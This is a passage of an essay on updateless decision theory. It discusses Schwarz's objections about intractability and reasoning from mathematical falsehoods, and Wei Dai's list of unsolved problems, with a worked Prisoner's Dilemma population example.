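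The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* could make the updateless advice easier to accept by treating it as cooperation with one's past self, without changing the theory of choice. Schwarz can still ask why a person should cooperate when her past self gains nothing from it. The reframing may also bring back the computational problem, because it is hard to see how someone can be bound by a commitment that her past self never worked out.

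With unlimited computation, Schwarz would still disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares that one should refuse the blackmailer. Someone who accepts the updateless answers can also accept every hardness theorem and conclude only that the correct act is often unknown. Intractability limits how useful the standard is, but it doesn't show which row of the table is right.

Another of Schwarz's objections does weaken the replies to the intractability argument. Under the theory he discusses, an agent must suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than its true output. Schwarz points out that there are no good models of how to reason from such a supposition. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. An updateless agent faces the same difficulty when it has to evaluate a mugging based on a digit of pi. A criterion must be defined even if it is not a procedure. Exact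 Bayesian inference over a stated prior is well defined even when nobody can carry it out. The comparison between updatelessness and Bayesian inference therefore fails wherever the value of a policy depends on what would be true if mathematics were different.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, later wrote that he was "really not sure" whether it was even on the right track, and that its main lesson may be that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. Two of the problems he lists, races to commit first and reasoning about mathematical falsehoods, come from limited computing power. Another is that people can't examine their own source code to see how their choices relate to those of others, as updateless agents are supposed to do.

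Other items on his list would trouble even an agent with unlimited computing power. People seem to care about themselves in particular rather than equally about every copy of themselves, and Dai's theory does not allow for such preferences. He is also puzzled by populations in which a few agents consider only what their own acts cause. Suppose such agents make up 10 percent of a large population, and everyone plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once with a stranger of unknown type, for the payoffs Gauthier's maximisers faced. If the updateless agents cooperate, they average 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, which is more than the 1/3 everyone would get if all defected. The other 10 percent defect and average about 0.93, so they have no reason to become updateless. Dai asks on what basis the theory then counts as an advance.

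One answer is that the defectors benefit from being mistaken for agents whose choices match everyone else's, as an undetected cheat benefits from other people's honesty. Another researcher expects infra-Bayesian methods to solve most of the problems on Dai's list, but Dai still considers most of them far from solved.
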